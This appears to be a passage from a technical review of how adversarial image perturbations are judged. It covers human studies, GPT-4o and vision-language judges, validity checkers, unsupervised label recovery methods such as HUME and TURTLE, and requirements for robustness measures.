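Fazlija and colleagues compared people with a later model, GPT-4o, on attacks that have no pixel limit. Three of the six attacks recolour a photograph, and the other three rework it with a diffusion model, a kind of image generator. The attacks targeted an adversarially trained ResNet-50, using 2,966 ImageNet photographs that it had labelled correctly before the attack.

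The final sample had 346 participants, all of whom had passed tests for colour blindness, comprehension and attention. Each rated 50 unaltered photographs and 50 images altered by one attack, on a scale from −2 ("definitely modified") to +2 ("definitely real"). GPT-4o rated the same kinds of image on the same scale, one at a time and without seeing the original.

Calling an attack imperceptible requires showing that people rate altered and unaltered images about equally. Fazlija and colleagues used an equivalence test for this, because an ordinary significance test may miss a difference simply for lack of data. The equivalence test assumes that the two average ratings differ by more than 0.2 points, and an attack passes only if the data rule this out in both directions. They chose 0.2 because the average rating of unaltered photographs varied by about that much between simulated panels of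 50 people.

| Attack | Attacks that fooled the classifier | People's rating, unaltered | People's rating, altered | GPT-4o's rating, altered | Altered images GPT-4o flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SemanticAdv (colour) | 14% | 0.92 | −1.06 | −0.91 | 89% |
| cAdv (colour) | 31% | 0.92 | −1.67 | −1.41 | 90% |
| Natural Color Fool (colour) | 92% | 1.03 | −1.69 | −1.50 | 95% |
| DiffAttack (diffusion) | 45% | 1.00 | −1.39 | −1.51 | 89% |
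| AdvPP (diffusion) | 8% | 0.59 | −0.52 | 0.50 | 29% |
| ACA (diffusion) | 43% | 0.72 | −1.16 | −0.63 | 61% |

No attack passed. Even for AdvPP, the least visible attack, the two averages were 1.1 points apart, more than five times the permitted difference. AdvPP, by Zhang, Zhang and Wischik, samples images from a distribution fitted around the original. When real photographs were mixed with AdvPP or ACA images, people also became less sure about the real ones and took longer over the task.

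Fazlija and colleagues deliberately chose a robust network for the attacks to fool, and they suggest this may have forced larger changes to the images than in the original papers. These attacks might be harder to spot if they only had to fool an ordinary network.

GPT-4o flagged about nine in ten altered images from four of the attacks and rated 96% of the unaltered photographs as real. It did much worse on ACA and missed most of the AdvPP images. On average, it rated the AdvPP images as probably real, while people leaned towards "modified". Checking one attack with GPT-4o costs at most about $4.90, compared with roughly £215 for the human study. Fazlija and colleagues recommend GPT-4o only as a first screen, which seems right because it failed on the least visible attack.

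Standard formulas for image quality did even worse. Fazlija and colleagues ranked the attacks by eight measures and combined the ranks. Natural Color Fool came first, although people found it the easiest to spot. AdvPP and ACA, the two that people found hardest to spot, came last.

Sample size may explain part of this. Several of the measures compare whole collections of images, and one of them, the Fréchet distance, tends to be larger for small collections. Natural Color Fool supplied about 2,700 successful images and AdvPP only about 240. But formulas that compare each image with its original also did badly. TOPIQ, the best of 15, rarely had a correlation above 0.3 with people's ratings, and for three attacks the correlation was close to zero.

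Nobody asked the participants what the pictures showed, so their ratings don't measure whether the label changed. This matters most for ACA, which produces new pictures that only vaguely resemble the originals. Some of them may have lost the original class, and the ratings can't be used to tell which. GPT-4o's ratings have the same limitation, so a tester can't use them to find invalid adversarial images.

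### Automatic checks from software testing

Software engineers face the same problem when they generate pictures to test a classifier. They ask whether each picture is valid, meaning that a person would recognise it as one of the classes the classifier handles, and whether it has kept its original label. If a 5 turns into a clean 6, the picture is valid but its label has changed.

*When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs* (Riccio and Tonella, 2022) compares two automatic validity checkers, DAIV and SelfOracle, with 220 people. Both checkers use networks that compress and rebuild an image, trained on the same images as the classifier under test. They reject an image if the reconstruction is poor, which suggests that the image is unlike the training images. DAIV sets its threshold by comparing normal training images with images of something else, such as clothes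 for a digit classifier. SelfOracle sets its threshold so that only about one normal image in 10,000 would fail.

Five test generators produced images that the classifier got wrong, starting from images of the digit 5 in two datasets and images of pizza in ImageNet. Two people judged each image, and the study dropped those on which they disagreed. On average, the automated checkers agreed with people 78% of the time, which Riccio and Tonella call a good match.

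People rejected only 95 of the 914 pictures on which the two raters agreed. A checker that accepted every picture would therefore have agreed with people about 88% of the time, which is higher than the 78% calculated with the same averaging.

DAIV caught 40 of the 95 invalid pictures and SelfOracle caught 29. Most of these catches came from one generator, which produced black-and-white house numbers. The checkers rejected almost all of those house numbers, including 46 that people could read. On the other generators' output, DAIV caught 10 of 65 invalid pictures and SelfOracle caught none.

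Many handwritten digits failed because their background was no longer completely black, which doesn't affect a person's judgement. Some ImageNet pictures passed even though people saw only an incoherent patchwork, because the network had learned to rebuild small details and could combine them into almost any image. Similarity to the training images is therefore a poor measure of whether an image has recognisable content.

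A perfect validity checker would still miss changes of label. Both checkers accepted all of the pictures that one generator, Sinvad, made from house-number 5s. People accepted 90% of them as valid, but only 9% of those valid pictures still showed a 5. Across the five generators, an average of 38% of the valid house numbers kept their label, so most of the errors that these tests reported on house numbers were not real errors.

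For this reason, Maryam, Biagiola and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation*, dropped automatic checkers and relied on 364 human assessors, again with two per picture. They compared three kinds of image generator, changing each one's codes little by little until the classifier gave a different answer. With the diffusion model and the larger of two step sizes, the results were:

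| Task | Pictures the classifier got wrong | Valid, according to both people | Valid and still the original class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 87 | 35 | 12 |
| House numbers | 95 | 22 | 4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 87 | 54 | 37 |
| ImageNet, teddy bear | 87 | 82 | 46 |
| ImageNet, pizza | 73 | 73 | 63 |

The study counted a picture as valid only if both people agreed, and just 162 of the 429 apparent errors (38%) met that standard. Some of the rest may be real errors too. A few of the starting pictures may never have shown the intended class, because the diffusion model made them from a written description and the study checked them with the classifier.

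The teddy bear pictures show most clearly why a judge has to name the class. People could recognise a class in 94% of them, but only 56% of the recognisable ones were still teddy bears. A judge that only checked whether a picture looks sensible would accept the other 44%.

### Errors that the judge and the tested model share

A judge's random mistakes add noise to a robustness score. Mistakes that the judge shares with the tested model do more damage, and they are likely when both learned from similar data.

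When a pretrained model acts as the judge, a tested model scores higher if it makes the same errors as the judge. If both mistake a perturbed horse for a deer, the tester discards the image and the tested model's error is left out of the score. If the perturbation has turned the horse into a deer but both models still answer "horse", the tester counts the tested model's error as a success.

Using several judges helps only to the extent that they make different mistakes. If three judges are each independently wrong on 20% of images, a majority vote is wrong on about 10%. If they are all wrong on the same images, the vote is still wrong on 20%.

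Zhang and colleagues offer a mathematical argument for preferring foundation models to fixed datasets as a standard, and it depends on the same condition. They treat each dataset i as giving a biased estimate of the truth,

μ_i = μ + ε_i,

where μ is the true value and the biases ε_i average out to zero. A foundation model learns from many datasets, so its estimate varies less than one based on a single dataset. With m equally large datasets, the variance is 1/m of the original.

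But this holds only if the biases are independent. If every two biases have a correlation of ρ, the remaining variance is ρ + (1 − ρ)/m of the original. For ρ = 0.6, this never falls below 60%, however many datasets the model learns from. Pictures and captions from the internet probably share biases, since photographers tend to choose similar subjects and viewpoints. Zhang and colleagues attribute CLIP's trouble with primates to the uneven mix of images online.

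In their test, one judge and one of the tested models are both ConvNeXts. This could have favoured the tested ConvNeXt, but Swin scored higher, so there is no obvious sign of this bias. A proper check would repeat the test with different kinds of judges and see whether the ranking changes.

### Judges that react to irrelevant context

GPT-4 and GPT-4o are old models by now, and newer ones may read attacked images much better, but a study from September 2026 gives reason for caution. *It's Not What the Image Shows* (Omar, Jabarin and colleagues, 2026) tested thirteen vision-language models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, as substitutes for human annotators. The models judged how literally each of 200 English sentences used a phrase such as "kicked the bucket". Some versions came with a picture of the right meaning, some with a picture of the wrong one, and some with no picture. The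 instructions told the models to ignore the picture.

Adding a picture of the right meaning changed 20.5% of the labels, and adding one of the wrong meaning changed 19.4%. Keeping the picture but deleting the instruction to ignore it changed 11.6%. For GPT-5.2, the corresponding figures were lower, at 10.0%, 9.1% and 7.7%. The judges weren't simply following the pictures, since only 37% of the labels that differed between the two pictures moved towards the meaning shown by the misleading one.

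Agreement with people stayed between 53.7% and 54.7% in all three conditions because the changes for the better and for the worse cancelled out, so measuring only overall agreement would not have revealed them.

These judges labelled sentences, so the percentages don't carry over to perturbed photographs, but the warning about averages still applies. Errors that cancel don't affect one model's robust accuracy, because the score depends only on how many failures the tester excludes. They do matter when someone uses the verdicts on individual images, for example to remove invalid images from a benchmark. There is also no reason to expect errors to cancel in a robustness test, because an attack pushes every image away from its original label.

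Omar and colleagues recommend that anyone who reports a judge's reliability also state the prompt and any irrelevant context. For a robustness test, that would include the image size, the list of classes and whether the judge saw the original.

### Showing the judge the original and asking several times

The results so far may understate how well a model could judge. GPT-4, GPT-4o and the three judges in Zhang's test all received only the altered image. A tester could also provide the clean image for comparison, which should make the task easier.

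The judge may learn to give the expected answer. Among Bartoldson's 2,629 failures, a judge that always answered "unchanged" would be right about 72% of the time but would find none of the invalid images. Overall accuracy doesn't show how often the judge is right on images whose content did change, so a tester needs to measure that separately. Comparing with the clean image also doesn't help if the judge's vision network can't tell the two images apart, as happened with the CLIP-blind pairs in *Eyes Wide Shut?*.

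Another safeguard is to question the judge in several ways. The tester can ask for the main object, then separately whether there is a horse and whether there is a deer, and change the order of the two images. If the answers conflict, a person looks at the image. This should catch many unstable verdicts like those Omar and colleagues found, but it can't catch a mistake that the judge makes consistently.

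An attacker can also cause consistent mistakes. Zhang, Narayan and Sarkar (2026), in *It Takes Little to Rewrite Perception*, found that very small pixel changes can make a current open vision-language model report a different object. They also found that checking whether the model's answers to several separate questions agree makes this rarer but doesn't prevent it.

That result concerns attacks aimed at the judge, whereas a standard robustness test attacks only the model under test. Bartoldson and colleagues note that the attacks on their model didn't fully transfer to GPT-4. The risk is greater when the search itself uses the judge, as in Zhang's test, because the search can then select images that the judge wrongly accepts. It is safer to finish the attack before using the judge.

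The order of the questions also matters, because the judge's naming of the original class from the altered image is stronger, independent evidence that the content survived if it hasn't yet seen the clean image. On Bartoldson's images, GPT-4 would have settled 1,160 cases this way, though some of these would have been lucky guesses, and left 1,469 for people to check. A stronger model would presumably leave fewer.

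## Can the intended classes be learned without labels?

Suppose a program has to sort pictures of red circles, blue circles, red squares and blue squares into two groups. It can sort them by colour or by shape. Both ways give two equal, tidy groups, and the pictures don't show which one the user wants. A perturbation that turns a red circle blue changes the content if the task is to sort by colour, but not if it is to sort by shape.

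A tester who asks GPT-4 to judge an attacked photograph avoids this problem by giving the model a list of class names. Several recent methods start with neither class names nor labelled examples. If these methods can find the classes people intend, a tester could check perturbations in unlabelled collections, such as a factory's inspection photographs.

### Why images alone don't determine the classes

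Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved a general version of the problem. They assume that each image results from a few independent factors z = (z₁, …, z_d), such as an object's shape, colour and position. A representation is disentangled if changing one factor changes only one of its numbers. For any such z with at least two factors, there are infinitely many reversible functions f such that

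- f(z) has exactly the same probability distribution as z, and
- every entry of f(z) depends on every entry of z.

The simplest case has two independent factors, z₁ and z₂, that each follow the standard bell curve. Their scaled sum and difference, ẑ₁ = (z₁ + z₂)/√2 and ẑ₂ = (z₁ − z₂)/√2, are also independent and follow the same bell curve, so a world with ẑ₁ and ẑ₂ as its basic factors can produce exactly the same pictures, equally often. Yet changing z₁ alone changes both ẑ₁ and ẑ₂, so a program that disentangles one pair leaves the other entangled. The pictures can't reveal which pair is basic, and *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) adds that even an infinite supply of images would not help.

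The theorem covers arbitrary data, but real images may have a structure that favours some solutions. The theorem shows that a method needs built-in preferences, called inductive biases, that suit the data. Locatello and colleagues also tested the biases of six existing methods by training more than 12,000 models on seven datasets. The random starting point and the settings seemed to matter more than the choice of method, and there seemed to be no way to identify the good models without labels.

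Even if a program perfectly disentangled colour from shape in a folder of unlabelled pictures, someone would still have to specify which of the two is the label before the pictures could be sorted into the intended classes.

### Augmentations decide what counts as content

Most methods that learn without labels use augmentations to teach a network which differences to ignore. Augmentations are changes to the training images that are supposed not to matter, such as cropping or shifting the colours. The network learns to give two altered copies of one image similar embeddings. *Self-Supervised Learning with Data Augmentations Provably Isolates Content from Style* (von Kügelgen, Sharma and colleagues, 2021) gives conditions under which this training separates content from everything else.

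They divide the factors into content c and style s, so that an image is x = f(c, s) and its altered copy is x̃ = f(c, s̃). They assume that:

1. The augmentation never changes c.
2. Every style factor has some chance of changing, and can take any value close to its old one.
3. The function f is smooth and reversible, so different factors always give different images.
4. The factors vary continuously, and practically every combination of values can occur.

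If c consists of n numbers, the encoder g gets n outputs between 0 and 1, and training minimises

E‖g(x) − g(x̃)‖² − H(g(x)).

The squared distance penalises any trace of style, because style differs between the copies. H is the entropy of the outputs, which is highest when they spread evenly over their range. The entropy term stops the network from giving every image the same output and rewards it for keeping all of the content. At the minimum, g(x) contains everything about c and nothing else, although it may encode c differently.

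This doesn't contradict the impossibility theorem, because the method receives extra information: pairs of images that share their content. Whoever chooses the augmentations supplies that information. An augmentation that recolours the shapes makes shape the content, while one that replaces circles with squares of the same colour makes colour the content. Von Kügelgen and colleagues say that the choice of augmentation implicitly defines content and style, and they advise keeping this in mind in medical imaging.

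They also tested common augmentations on computer-generated scenes, each showing one of seven objects (a teapot, a hare, a dragon and so on) under coloured lights. After training, they tried to predict the scene's properties from the embedding:

| Augmentation | Object class | Background colour |
|---|---|---|
| Small crops | 0.14 | 1.00 |
| Large crops | 0.28 | 1.00 |
| Rotation | 0.33 | 0.99 |
| Colour distortion | 0.42 | 0.01 |
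| Small crops and colour distortion | 1.00 | 0.02 |

A score of 1 means perfect prediction, and guessing the class would give about 0.14. When small crops were the only augmentation, the embedding encoded the background colour perfectly but nothing useful about the object. According to the theory, the class should have remained predictable from the embedding under every one of these augmentations, since none of them changes the object's class. It did remain predictable every time when the researchers changed the scene's settings and rendered it again. Augmenting the finished image changes several factors together and adds variation that the original scenes never had, so the theory's assumptions no longer hold exactly.

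The number of outputs also matters. With too few, the network encodes only a mixture of the content, and with too many, it encodes style in the extra outputs because that raises the entropy. Nobody knows the right number for photographs.

This approach alone is of little use for testing robustness, because it requires a list of harmless changes, as several definitions of content do, and adversarial perturbations aren't on that list.

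### HUME: labels that a simple classifier can reproduce

Gadetsky and Brbić (2023), in *The Pursuit of Human Labeling*, observe that a linear classifier can tell apart the classes people use when given embeddings from almost any good network. (A linear classifier scores each class with a weighted sum of the embedding's numbers and picks the class with the highest score.) Their method, HUME, therefore searches through possible labelings of a dataset for one that linear classifiers can reproduce in two different embedding spaces.

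One space comes from a network trained without labels on the dataset itself. The other comes from a large pretrained model such as DINOv2. HUME needs to know the number of classes, K, and then works as follows:

1. Choose K random directions in the dataset's own embedding space, one for each class.
2. Draw two separate random samples of images, and label every image by the directions closest to its embedding.
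3. Train a linear classifier to reproduce these labels from the large model's embeddings, using only one of the samples.
4. Measure its loss on the other sample.
5. Move the K directions slightly so as to lower that loss, and repeat from step 2.

Any labeling produced in step 2 is already close to linear in the dataset's own space, so only the large model's space has to test it. With W for the K directions, τ_W for the labeling they produce and f_W for the classifier trained to reproduce it, the search solves

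min over W of L(f_W(X_test), τ_W(X_test)) − η·H(τ̄_W).

The entropy term H guards against a trivial solution in which HUME puts every image in one class and a classifier could reproduce the labels perfectly. The vector τ̄_W holds the share of images in each class, and its entropy is 0 if one class takes everything and about 2.3 if ten classes are equally large. With η set to 10, ten equal classes lower the objective by 23. This suits CIFAR-10, whose classes are equal in size, but it would work against finding a rare class, such as defective parts in a factory. Gadetsky and Brbić list HUME's assumption that the class proportions are known as a limitation. The entropy term also can't distinguish a split by colour from a split by shape, since both divide the folder into equal halves.

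The groups that HUME finds have no names, so scoring them means pairing each group with a human class in the way that gives the most matches. The scored labels are a majority vote over 100 runs per dataset. With DINOv2 as the large model, HUME matched the human labels on 90.8% of test images in STL-10 (another set of photographs in ten classes), 88.4% in CIFAR-10 and 51.1% in ImageNet. A linear classifier trained on the true labels reached 88.9% on STL-10 and 89.5% on CIFAR-10. This comparison favours HUME, because the linear classifier used only the dataset's own embeddings, without DINOv2.

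Among the labelings that HUME tried on CIFAR-10, those with a lower loss tended to be closer to the human labeling, with a correlation of 0.93. This is good evidence for the underlying idea, at least on this dataset.

### TURTLE: the widest gap between groups

Gadetsky, Jiang and Brbić (2024), in *Let Go of Your Labels with Unsupervised Transfer*, removed the need to train a network on each new dataset. Their method, TURTLE, uses only the embeddings φ₁, …, φ_K of existing large models, usually CLIP and DINOv2. (K now counts models instead of classes.) A candidate labeling is the average of one linear classifier per model,

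τ_θ(x) = (1/K) Σ_k softmax(θ_k·φ_k(x)),

where softmax turns scores into probabilities. The search solves

min over θ of Σ_k Σ_x L(w_k·φ_k(x), τ_θ(x)) − γ Σ_k H(τ̄_k),

where w_k is a separate linear classifier that has had ten training steps to reproduce the labeling in model k's embeddings. The entropy term does the same job as in HUME, applied to the class shares τ̄_k that each model's part of the labeling produces.

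TURTLE trains and scores w_k on the same images, which would normally be a mistake. The justification depends on the margin, the distance from the boundary between two groups to the nearest embedding. If four embeddings lie on a line at −3, −2, 2 and 3, a boundary at 0 has a margin of 2, while one that separates only −3 from the rest has a margin of at most ½. Gadetsky and colleagues show for two classes, in an argument they call rather informal, that minimising this kind of loss favours labelings with wide margins, which limit errors on new images.

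So how TURTLE would sort the coloured shapes depends on the embeddings. If they place red and blue further apart than circles and squares, the widest gap is between the colours.

The search alternates between updating the classifiers and updating the labeling for 6,000 rounds. The researchers repeat it with 50 combinations of settings and choose one of the resulting labelings without using labels. For each candidate, they train a linear classifier on nine tenths of the images and check whether it predicts the candidate's classes on the rest. On 20 of 26 datasets, this method picked a labeling within 1.5 points of the best candidate. A single search on ImageNet takes about five minutes.

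The table compares TURTLE, using DINOv2 and a small CLIP model, with a linear classifier trained on human labels from DINOv2's embeddings alone:

| Dataset | TURTLE | Trained on labels |
|---|---|---|
| Flower species | 99.7% | 99.7% |
| Satellite images | 95.5% | 97.3% |
| Pet breeds | 90.9% | 96.6% |
| Dishes of food | 84.1% | 94.9% |
| ImageNet | 66.3% | 86.2% |
| Textures | 57.0% | 85.0% |
| Car models | 32.6% | 91.3% |
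| Aircraft models | 25.3% | 87.8% |
| Tissue with or without cancer | about 50% | 87.5% |

With a larger CLIP model, TURTLE reaches 72.4% on ImageNet, 89.1% on CIFAR-100 and 98.0% on handwritten digits. On average over the 26 datasets, it outperforms CLIP when CLIP is given the class names.

The bottom rows matter most for judging perturbations. A classifier trained with labels easily identifies car models and cancerous tissue from DINOv2's embeddings, so the embeddings clearly separate those classes. Without labels, TURTLE settled on other groups, and on the tissue images it did no better than guessing between the two classes. Either another grouping has a wider margin or the search failed to find the grouping with the widest one. For cars, colour and camera angle are obvious candidates for the other grouping. If TURTLE grouped cars by colour, the method would count a repainted car as changed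 content.

### Later methods and broader classes

A later method scores about the same as TURTLE on the standard benchmarks, with 99.3% on CIFAR-10, 89% on CIFAR-100 and 70.4% on ImageNet. Baydar and Akbas (2025), in *Unsupervised Image Classification with Adaptive Nearest Neighbor Selection and Cluster Ensembles*, train several clustering layers on top of a frozen network, combine their groups into a consensus, and train a classifier on the result.

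These methods do much worse when the human classes are broader. CIFAR-100 also has a coarser set of labels, which merges its 100 classes into 20. HUME matched only 55.5% of those labels, compared with 72.5% for a classifier trained on them. In the benchmark *VLM4Cluster* (2026), eight established methods scored between 50.8% and 60.2% on the same 20 classes. One of the classes, "vehicles 1", includes buses and trains, while "vehicles 2" includes streetcars and tractors. Nobody would arrive at that division from the photographs alone, but the methods are scored against it.

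### Networks also learn labelings that nobody would choose

HUME and TURTLE both assume that a labeling that is easy to learn is likely to be a human one. *Task Discovery* (Atanov, Filatov and colleagues, 2022) searched for easily learned labelings and found many that no person would pick.

An agreement score measures how easily a network learns a set of labels. Two copies of the network start from different random settings and train on the same labels, and the score is the share of new images on which they agree. On CIFAR-10, the score is close to 0.5 (chance) for random two-way labels and around 0.85 for labels that divide the ten human classes into two sets of five.

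The researchers then searched for labelings that raise the score, and took 32 that scored about as high as the human ones. Pairs of these labelings agreed on only 51% of images on average, where the lowest possible figure is 50%, so they were almost unrelated to one another. They were also mostly unlike the human labelings. Some seemed to follow colour, separating blue skies and seas from orange pictures.

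A clearer, artificial example is to label each image by whether one particular pixel has more than a certain amount of green. Networks learn this rule with 96% accuracy on new images, and the agreement score is about 0.98. They do use that pixel, since their accuracy barely changes when random noise replaces all the others and falls to 50% when only that pixel is randomised. A person who saw the two groups would think the labels were random. A tester who judged perturbations by these labels could count a one-pixel change as a change of content and miss the replacement of a horse with a truck.

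Networks may even learn such labelings instead of human ones when both fit the training data. Atanov and colleagues trained networks on images for which a human label and a discovered label coincided, then tested them on images for which the two conflicted. Accuracy on the human classes of CIFAR-10 was 41%, compared with 78% with an ordinary split.

HUME and TURTLE are partly protected against this. They allow only labelings that are linear in the embeddings, or averages of such labelings, and a single pixel is unlikely to account for much of a good embedding. Gadetsky and colleagues avoided more flexible labelings for this reason. Using two embedding spaces also excludes labelings that are easy to learn from only one network's embeddings. But every good network encodes colour, background and viewpoint, so agreement between two networks doesn't exclude labelings based on them.

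When Atanov and colleagues ran their search on embeddings from a network trained to ignore colour changes, the results looked more like the CIFAR-10 classes. This fits the theory about augmentations. The human classes became easier to find because someone had already decided that colour didn't matter.

### Keeping several labelings and asking for a few labels

If the images allow several sensible labellings, a method can keep them all and let a person choose. *Diversify and Disambiguate* (2022) presents DivDis, a two-stage framework that does this when the given labels could mean more than one thing. Suppose every labelled example is either a red circle marked A or a blue square marked B, so the letters could stand for colours or shapes. DivDis learns different possible meanings from these examples and from unlabelled pictures, then uses a few more labels to select one. In this example, a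 label on one blue circle would be enough to choose between colour and shape.

Choosing from a longer list is also cheap. Suppose there are 32 two-way labelings, as unrelated as those in *Task Discovery*, and one is the intended one. The probability that a wrong labeling matches the human labels on ten randomly chosen images is 2 × (½)¹⁰, or about 1 in 500. The factor of two is there because the names of the two groups can be swapped. The chance that any of the 31 wrong labelings matches all ten is about 6%. Reznik and colleagues paid 24 cents per image for ten human judgments, so labeling ten images at that rate would cost $2.40.

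However, the human labeling has to be among the candidates, and in *Task Discovery* it mostly wasn't. When it is missing, ten labels can show that every candidate is wrong, but they aren't enough to find the right one.

The recovered groups can also help decide which images people should label. Portella, Santos and Almeida (2026), in *Unsupervised Transfer Clustering for Mitigating Cold Start in Active Prompt Learning*, sort unlabelled images with HUME or TURTLE and select the image assigned to each group with the most confidence. People label those images, and the labels are used to adapt CLIP to the task. On six of eight datasets, this gave higher accuracy than the same procedure with a simpler grouping method. A tester could use the same approach to name the groups and find out early if they don't correspond to anything useful.

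### Human choices in unlabelled data

HUME and TURTLE often find human classes, which seems surprising given the impossibility theorem. One explanation, from Lao (2026) in *Position*, is that unlabeled image collections still carry a lot of human supervision.

Part of it comes from the choice of pictures. A photographer who centres a tiger in the frame has marked it as the subject. ImageNet's makers collected its images around the categories of a dictionary-like database. Even a web search for "cup" returns mostly cups with their handles pointing to the right. Lao also points to DINO-family networks, which improved with more training data as long as the pictures centred on objects, but got worse when the extra data were more generic.

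The rest comes from the training objective. Many methods teach a network that a mirrored picture shows the same thing as the original. This works for pictures of cats, but mirroring a road sign can reverse its meaning.

To see how common this dependence is, Lao surveyed papers from CVPR, a leading computer vision conference. The share with "unsupervised" in the title fell from nearly 4% in 2021 to about 1% in 2025. Among 17,435 full papers read by a language model, the share described as unsupervised or self-supervised rose from 10.13% in 2015 to 22.17% in 2021, then fell to 12.85% in 2025. A manual check of the 287 papers from 2020 to 2025 with "unsupervised" in the title showed that a growing share relied on networks pretrained by others. DINO, CLIP and MoCo were among the most common, and HUME and TURTLE use the same three families.

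The survey describes how researchers work but doesn't measure how much of a method's success comes from human choices. One could also object that every learning method needs assumptions, so the word "unsupervised" was never meant literally. Lao accepts that assumptions are unavoidable and asks authors to state them, including the pretraining data and the changes a network learned to ignore.

Inherited human choices are welcome in a judge of content, since the aim is to agree with people. But they suggest that such a judge will fail on kinds of images that people rarely take and post online. TURTLE sorts photographs of flowers and pets well, and these are common online, while microscope images of lymph tissue are not. TURTLE's results also depend partly on human language, because CLIP learned from captions that people wrote.

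### Testing a perturbation with a recovered labeling

None of these papers proposes using its labeling to judge perturbations, but the procedure would be simple:

1. Run TURTLE on unaltered, unlabelled images and fix the resulting labeling τ.
2. Compute the group of the original image, τ(x), and of the altered image, τ(x + δ).
3. If the groups match, treat the content as unchanged and expect the tested model to keep its answer.
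4. If they differ, leave the image out or send it to a person.

The groups don't need names, because the tester only has to detect whether the perturbation moved the image from one group to another. The result can be correct even if the image starts in the wrong group. For example, if τ groups an image of a horse with the deer both before and after a harmless perturbation, it correctly reports no change.

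A labeling recovered without human labels is best suited to a test that has none, such as DeepBench, which counts every changed answer as an error. The recovered labeling could be used to remove some of the alterations that changed the image's content. Where human labels exist, as they do for CIFAR-10, a linear classifier trained on them would be better at detecting such changes from the same embeddings.

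Errors in the groups become errors in the measurement. If τ merges horses and deer into one group, a perturbation that turns a horse into a deer is missed. If τ splits horses into those on grass and those on sand, a change of background is counted as a change of content. The tester has to supply the number of groups, which affects both errors.

A harder problem is that τ is an ordinary classifier, a linear one on top of a frozen network. Comparing τ(x) with τ(x + δ) applies the prediction-change test to a second model, so it measures content only if that model is robust. Attacks within the usual limits can change the embeddings of ordinary CLIP almost arbitrarily, and high accuracy on clean images does not show that a model is robust to such attacks.

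The judge and the tested model share the most errors when both use the same embeddings. Suppose a company tests a classifier built on DINOv2, and the judge is a TURTLE labeling of DINOv2's embeddings. If both have found the same classes, they are nearly the same classifier, so the tester discards nearly all of the failures and the model scores almost perfectly however fragile it is.

Robust embeddings would help, and TURTLE accepts any embeddings, so it could run on the adversarially trained CLIP models of Croce and colleagues. It could also run on a network like LipSim's, whose embeddings never move further than the image does. With such a network, if an image's embedding lies at distance m from the nearest boundary between groups, no perturbation with an ℓ2 size below m can change its group. TURTLE already searches for wide margins, which would make m larger. As with every guarantee of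 this kind, the judge would also miss any real change of content caused by a perturbation smaller than m.

The accuracies above all come from unaltered images, so they do not show how a recovered labeling performs on attacked images. A first experiment could test this without new human labels. TURTLE could sort the attacked CIFAR-10 images that Bartoldson's raters have already judged, first using embeddings from an ordinary CLIP model and then from a robust one. The results would show how many of the 727 invalid images each labeling identifies and how many of the 1,902 valid ones it wrongly rejects.

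## How should a measure be checked before a robustness score relies on it?

The attacked CIFAR-10 images that Bartoldson's raters labelled can test any judge, not only a recovered labeling. The two error rates to record are α, the share of the 727 invalid images that the judge accepts, and β, the share of the 1,902 valid images that it rejects. GPT-4 gave the original label to only 1,160 images, so it rejected at least 742 valid ones, a β of at least 39%.

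Experiments can show that a measure is rarely wrong on the kind of images the tester will use, but they can't certify it for all images, because a measure that was right about every pair would amount to a perfect classifier.

### Seven requirements

| Requirement | Experiment |
|---|---|
| Agrees with people about changed labels | People label images before and after perturbation, and the tester reports α and β separately |
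| Works on attacked images | Measure α and β again on the results of a strong attack |
| Withstands optimisation | Attack the measure in both directions, and have people label the results |
| Is independent of the tested model | Compare β on attacks against that model with β on attacks against unrelated models |
| Has one threshold that suits every class | Fix the threshold on some classes and measure α and β on each of the others |
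| Recognises images with no valid label | Include static, blends of two classes and pictures that people cannot read |
| Is affordable | Multiply the price of a verdict by the number of verdicts the test needs |

For the first requirement, a tester needs an equivalence test like the one in *SCOOTER* to claim that a judge agrees with people.

It is hard to measure whether a judge's errors are independent of a model's. *LAION-C* (Li, Klein et al., 2025) compares people and models by error consistency, κ, which is 1 if two observers make mistakes on exactly the same images and 0 if their mistakes overlap only as much as chance predicts. If a judge and a model are each right on 80% of images and their errors are independent, they should both be right or both be wrong on 68% of images. If the actual figure is 90%, κ is (0.90 − 0.68)/(1 − 0.68), or about 0.69.

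A tester can't calculate a useful κ from successful attacks alone, because the tested model is wrong on every valid image among them. The tester could use randomly distorted images instead, but they don't show whether an attack on the model also misleads the judge. Comparing β across attacks on different models tests that directly.

A threshold can fail on new kinds of change as well as on new classes. *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System* (Hu, Salay and colleagues, 2022) used about 2,000 people to estimate how much change human recognition tolerates. It measured change from 0 to 1 with a formula that estimates how much visual information an image has lost. Each kind of alteration has its own limits. Artificial frost, for example, could reach 0.84 before people's accuracy dropped and 0.91 before their answers became less consistent. An alteration's settings can't replace this scale,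 because the same brightening hides an object in a bright picture and reveals one in a dark picture. The participants had to recognise cars, so the limits would need checking before anyone used them for birds.

Test images with no valid label can be taken from *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?* (Xu, Dickens and colleagues, 2026), which analysed human answers under 65 combinations of distortion and strength, with 16 possible classes. People did significantly better than guessing in 54 of the combinations. A judge should answer "none" for most images from the other 11.

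A strong judge may recognise some images that people cannot. Li and colleagues tested 19 people on heavily distorted photographs and found that the best models now match or beat the best human observers. If a judge correctly names an object that no person can see, some information about the object has survived, but the image has no valid label by the human standard. The tester has to decide beforehand whether surviving information or human recognition matters for the task.

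The cost of judging images depends on where the judge is used. At Reznik's rate of 24 cents an image, it would cost about $70,000 to have people label 3,000 successful attacks on each of the 98 models Bunzel listed in the main CIFAR-10 setting.

Even an automatic judge becomes expensive if it has to check every image an attack tries. The attacks in *Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026) use up to 12,000 queries per image, counting both forward and backward passes through the network, or roughly 6,000 candidate images. At a tenth of a cent per verdict, judging every candidate for 1,000 test images would cost $6,000.

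### Five mathematical properties

Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations*, propose a different kind of checklist. They want a number for how far a model's embeddings spread when someone compresses, blurs or brightens an image. All embeddings have length 1, and a higher number means less robustness. The number should have five properties:

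1. It always lies between 0 and 1.
2. Allowing more alterations never lowers it.
3. It is 0 if every altered image has the same embedding as the original.
4. It is 1 if some set of the embeddings balances out to zero, as when they point evenly in all directions.
5. Rotating the whole embedding space doesn't change it.

Of the three candidate measures compared, only DivergenceRadius has all five properties. It is the radius of the smallest ball that contains all the embeddings. The other two use the smallest cosine similarity between any two embeddings and the largest straight-line distance between any two.

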